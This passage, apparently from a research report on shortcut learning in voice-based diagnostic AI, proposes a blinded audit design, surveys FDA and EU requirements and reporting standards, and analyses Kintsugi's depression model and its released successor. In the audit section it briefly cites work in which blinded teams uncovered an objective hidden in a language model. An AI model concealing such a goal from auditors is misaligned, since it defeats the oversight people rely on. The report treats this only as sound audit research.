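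Before the audit, the team would check that each model relies on its planted cue by scoring the same test recordings with and without the cue. If a model ignores the cue, the audit's failure to report it does not count as a miss. Bolaños and colleagues could not run this check because their clips with and without each accompanying sound were different recordings. Keeping both versions of each recording also avoids a problem described in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026). Altering a recording to test for a spectral cue may also hide legitimate evidence, so a drop in performance is ambiguous.

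The auditors should not know which models contain a shortcut or what the cues are. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which three of four blinded teams found an objective hidden in a language model. It also notes that people can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so each team would need new cues. AI auditors can start each test with no memory of earlier ones, but they may report problems that don't exist. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blinded AI auditor examined an ordinary language model with no planted behavior. It correctly reported nothing hidden in 8% of attempts with one prompt, and in 49% and 53% with two others. The experiment should therefore include clean models, because without them an auditor that often raises false alarms would appear to have an excellent detection rate.

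Half of the auditors should work without access to the activations, to measure what that access adds. They would have the recordings, the diagnoses and the model's scores, and could run silence tests and no-audio baselines. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates interpretability tools similarly, by how much better an AI agent predicts a model's behavior with the tool than without it. If the planted shortcut is a hum, the auditors without access might do just as well, because a silence test should find it. Access is more likely to help when the shortcut is a microphone's effect on speech, which is harder to detect in silence.

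Each auditor would submit a verdict, name the suspected cue and predict how a specific change to the recordings would alter the model's scores. The team could then make that change and check the prediction. This would also make vague answers such as "continuous sound" testable, because the auditor would have to specify which sound to add or remove.

Suppose auditors find the cue in 15 of 20 planted models and report a shortcut in 4 of 40 decoy and untouched models. The detection rate is 75% (95% confidence interval 51% to 91%) and the false-alarm rate is 10% (3% to 24%). These intervals assume independent results, so the team should vary the speakers and the auditors as well as the models' random starting points. Some apparent false alarms could be natural shortcuts in the original recordings, so the team should test every reported cue before counting it as an error.

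The chance that a model cleared by the audit still relies on a shortcut depends on the two rates and on how common shortcuts are. If 30 of 100 voice models in development relied on a shortcut, an audit with these rates would, on average, miss 7.5 of them and correctly clear 63 of the other 70. About 11% of the models it cleared would still rely on a shortcut. If 60 of the 100 did, that figure would be about 29%.

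An audit that finds planted cues may still miss natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* raises this doubt about behaviors that researchers train into language models. It applies here too, because a hum is one simple sound, while a model may encode age across many features. Poor results would be easier to interpret, because an audit that misses a strong hum is unlikely to find a subtler shortcut.

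## What is required and reported before clinical use

Regulators ask the developers of voice tools mostly about their data and results, and much less about what the model has learned internally. The rules are still changing. In October 2026 the main American guidance on AI devices was a draft, and the European Union's AI Act will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

### The FDA's draft guidance

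In the United States, software that screens for or diagnoses a disease can count as a medical device, which may need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), describes what the agency would like to see in an application for a device that contains AI. Developers may use another approach if it satisfies the law, and they will still be able to do so once the guidance is final. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026, but it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

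In the draft, the agency asks for external validation. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the model's developers should not have access to the test data. The agency suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. Developers should process test data only as the finished product would, so they should not denoise test recordings unless the product also denoises its recordings.

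The FDA also wants results for important subgroups, generally including sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and data collection equipment. These results can expose some shortcuts. In the Bridge2AI data, for example, scoring Americans separately removed any advantage from recognizing Canadians. But subgroup results can't help when all the recordings from a device or site come from patients.

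The draft describes shortcut learning without using the term. In one example, the same instrument produced the images of all the diseased cases. In another, a model uses demographic information because one group was more often ill in the training data. The FDA warns that such errors are especially hard to notice when the test data contain the same confounder, as when two hospitals both have patients who are older than their controls.

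To address this, the agency asks developers to describe how patient characteristics, equipment and recording conditions are distributed in their data. Its section on data management does not recommend a specific test, such as a no-audio baseline or a matched cohort. Elsewhere, the agency expects developers to compare a diagnostic device with a clinician, another validated device or standard care on the same patients. Adding a classifier that uses only age and sex to this comparison would take very little extra work.

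The FDA asks for the model's architecture, features, parameters and training method, in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model. This information describes how the developer built the model but not which cues the model learned. The FDA does not ask for probes, ablation or sparse autoencoders in the section on model description. In an appendix, it discusses explanations as something a device might show its users, and warns that badly designed ones could seriously mislead them.

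The FDA has already finalized separate guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Under such a plan, a developer describes future changes in the application and can make them after authorization without applying again. Retraining a voice model on new recordings could introduce a shortcut that the original validation could not have detected, so the tests in the plan matter as much as the original ones.

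### European rules

In the EU, an AI tool for medical diagnosis is subject to both the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which already applies, and the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Until May 2026, there was disagreement over whether medical devices should also count as high-risk systems under the AI Act. A political agreement confirmed that they do, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The industry association MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* describes the result as parallel requirements under both laws. The same agreement delayed the AI Act's requirements for these devices until August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

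The Medical Device Regulation covers devices from bandages to pacemakers. It requires a clinical evaluation showing that a device is safe and performs as intended in its target patients. It has no AI-specific rules about testing at new sites, reporting results by subgroup, controlling for confounders or inspecting a model's internals, although an assessor may raise any of these when judging the clinical evidence.

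The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is more specific about data. Developers of high-risk systems have to use training and test data that are representative of the people and setting the system is intended for, and they have to examine the data for biases and try to correct them. These biases could include a difference in age or microphone between patients and controls, though the Act does not mention confounders. Developers also have to evaluate the system on independent test data, but the data do not have to come from another hospital. They have to report performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate".

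The Act also lets the outside body that certifies a system request access to the trained model and its parameters if all other reasonable ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. The body could use this access to audit the model's internal features, but the Act does not require it to.

### Reporting and appraisal standards

Researchers have written separate standards for published studies. These are voluntary unless a journal or regulator requires them. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what to report about a model that predicts a diagnosis or outcome, and STARD-AI (2025) does the same for studies of diagnostic accuracy. PROBAST+AI (2025) is a set of questions for judging how far to trust a prediction model or its evaluation.

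A study can follow TRIPOD+AI without any external validation, because the standard covers model development as well as evaluation. It does call for reporting performance in key subgroups, and STARD-AI calls for researchers to address algorithmic bias and fairness. Neither standard requires a test for shortcuts or an inspection of the model's activations, so a paper could comply fully and still omit the no-audio baseline that Shukla and colleagues want every voice study to report.

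Appraisal questions come closer to addressing the problems found in voice data. The original PROBAST, from 2019, already asked whether the study had a suitable design and whether researchers had measured the predictors in the same way for everyone. A reviewer could use these questions to object to a voice dataset if patients and controls were recruited through different routes or recorded on different microphones. But the reviewer can answer them only from what the paper discloses, which may not include the microphones used. The FDA's draft cites the original PROBAST when it discusses leakage between development and test data.

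### Kintsugi's 2025 validation

Kintsugi, a California startup, developed software that looks for signs of depression in how people speak rather than what they say. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (2025), Mazur, Costantino and colleagues tested the first version, Kintsugi Voice v1. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but it is the company's own evaluation. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and owned shares in it, and the company had full control of the data.

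The researchers recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media. Each participant answered the question "How was your day?" in English on their own device and filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more counted as moderate to severe depression. This self-reported score was the reference, rather than a clinician's diagnosis. Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, 14,898 remained after the researchers excluded those who were ineligible or whose audio was invalid.

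Mazur and colleagues used recordings from 10,442 people for training and 4,456 for validation. They report in the supplement that no samples overlapped and that they balanced the two sets on demographics and PHQ-9 scores. This keeps the training and validation samples separate, but it is not external validation, because both sets come from one dataset with the same recruitment, prompt and questionnaire.

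The model classified 3,536 people in the validation set and labeled the other 920 "Further Evaluation Recommended". Sensitivity and specificity exclude those 920. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| People classified | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71.3% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% | 71.5% |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% | 71.6% |
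| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| 60 and over | 63.4% | 86.8% | 75.1% |

Leaving out the uncertain cases makes the tool look better than it would in a clinic that must act on them. If the clinic followed up everyone the model flagged or classed as uncertain, and the 920 uncertain cases included the same share of depressed people as the rest, sensitivity would be about 77% and specificity about 58%. The FDA draft recommends a similar check for recordings that a device rejects as low quality, since those may be the difficult cases.

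Depression was also far more common in the sample than in the general population. Of the people the model flagged, 69.3% had a PHQ-9 score of at least 10. If 8.6% of people were depressed, the national figure that Mazur and colleagues cite for major depressive episodes, about one in five flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### What the study shows about shortcuts

The recruitment avoids one common source of shortcuts. People with and without depression responded to the same advertisements and prompt, and the researchers learned who was depressed only from the questionnaire.

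The subgroup results also make it unlikely that the model detects only sex. The widths of the confidence intervals imply that roughly 48% of the women and 37% of the men the model classified had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. Calling every woman depressed and every man healthy would therefore give a balanced accuracy of about 55%, compared with the model's 72%. The model did equally well among women and among men, and within either group a person's sex can't help predict depression. Mazur and colleagues report only two age bands, so nobody can calculate how well exact age alone would predict it.

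The model may still use sex to some extent. It flagged men less often than women whether or not they were depressed, which lowered its sensitivity and raised its specificity for men. Mazur and colleagues note that this could happen if the model treated a masculine voice as a sign of good mental health. They also suggest that the model saw too few men during training. Another explanation is that men express depression less audibly. Comparing the scores of men and women with the same PHQ-9 score would show how large the difference is, but not which explanation is right.

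Mazur and colleagues converted all the recordings to a standard format to limit differences between devices. This removes traces of the original file type, such as those Gauder and colleagues found in Alzheimer's recordings, but not the effects of the microphone or the room. Mazur and colleagues report no results by device type, and their study has no clinical sites to compare.

The paper and its supplement contain no silence test, no-audio baseline or internal feature audit. The closest thing to an audit is a three-dimensional plot of the model's internal representation, marked with PHQ-9 scores. Mazur and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that the model has learned useful information about depression. But a model using a shortcut that predicts PHQ-9 scores would also arrange people by score.

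The model's inputs include a speaker embedding, a vector designed to tell voices apart, so sex and other personal characteristics are probably easy to detect from them. Each participant appears only once, so recognizing individuals could not have raised the score. There is no public evidence on whether this version used microphones, rooms or other recording conditions as a shortcut.

### The pivotal study and the company's closure

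Kintsugi planned to offer the FDA a comparison of its device's output with a clinician's diagnosis from a structured interview, the SCID-5. The *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a study of up to 1,000 English-speaking American adults aged 22 or over. The interview is a stronger reference standard than a self-reported questionnaire, and using new participants would have been a better test than splitting the old data.

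No sensitivity or specificity from this study is public. The company's founder, Grace Chang, presented slides to an FDA advisory committee and, in *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, describes the product as validated in the pivotal study, but the slides contain no results to support this. The 75% sensitivity and specificity in the slides are hypothetical figures for a model that matched the SCID-5 perfectly, given a low kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.28. Chang also argues in the slides that a tool that gave no clear answer for 35% of people would still greatly increase screening.

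The slides include a testimonial from Dreavita, a behavioral health platform that used the software, and a claim that the software earned back 19 times its cost there, but neither is evidence of diagnostic accuracy.

Kintsugi met the FDA four times between 2022 and 2025 to discuss applying through De Novo, a route for devices with no existing equivalent. The company closed without clearance in early 2026. Accounts differ on how far it got. Chang's slides refer to the company's "FDA De Novo submission", but according to *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, it never filed one. In her closing statement, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang writes that the company "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which readers could mistake for an approval. According to *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, the company failed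 to secure clearance in time. None of these accounts attributes the failure to a shortcut.

### The released successor model

When it closed, Kintsugi released a newer model with downloadable weights. The model card, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, describes a fine-tuned version of Whisper Small, trained and evaluated on recordings of about 35,000 people. Results for the earlier model do not apply to this one, because it has a different architecture and more training data. The card describes the model as "clinical-grade" but gives no sensitivity or specificity, only code for calculating them. It lists as possible problems lower performance in noisy or uncontrolled recordings and biases related to language, accent or demographics.

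Outside researchers have started to use the model. *HiMA-MDD* (2026) includes it in a larger system that also analyzes transcripts, and reserves 56 interviews from the extended version of DAIC-WOZ for the final test. These interviews come from a different source than Kintsugi's recordings. But a score for the whole system would not show how well the voice model works alone, since the transcripts could supply most of the evidence.

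The company also published the model's scores for 15,147 validation and test recordings. The data file, *dam-dataset*, contains each person's age, gender, ethnicity, state, income and questionnaire answers, along with automatic ratings of sound quality. It leaves out the audio for privacy. Anyone could use the file to calculate a no-audio baseline, compare the model's scores within narrow age bands, or check whether noisier recordings get higher depression scores. The file doesn't include the type of device, although participants used phones, tablets and a web app.

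The published counts need checking first. The training, validation and test sets contain 23,743, 6,047 and 5,353 people, which adds up to 35,143, but the stated total is 34,457. The difference of 686 may mean some people have recordings in more than one set, which would let the model benefit from recognizing their voices. It may also be a mistake, since the same table's total of 863 hours leaves out the 153 hours of test recordings. The released file includes a code for each person, so outsiders can look for overlap between the validation and test sets, but they can't check either against the training set, which was not released.

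Because the weights are public, researchers can also look beyond the scores. They could record volunteers on two microphones at once and compare the model's outputs, or train probes on its activations and ablate the features they find. Outsiders could do neither while the model was a commercial product with private weights.
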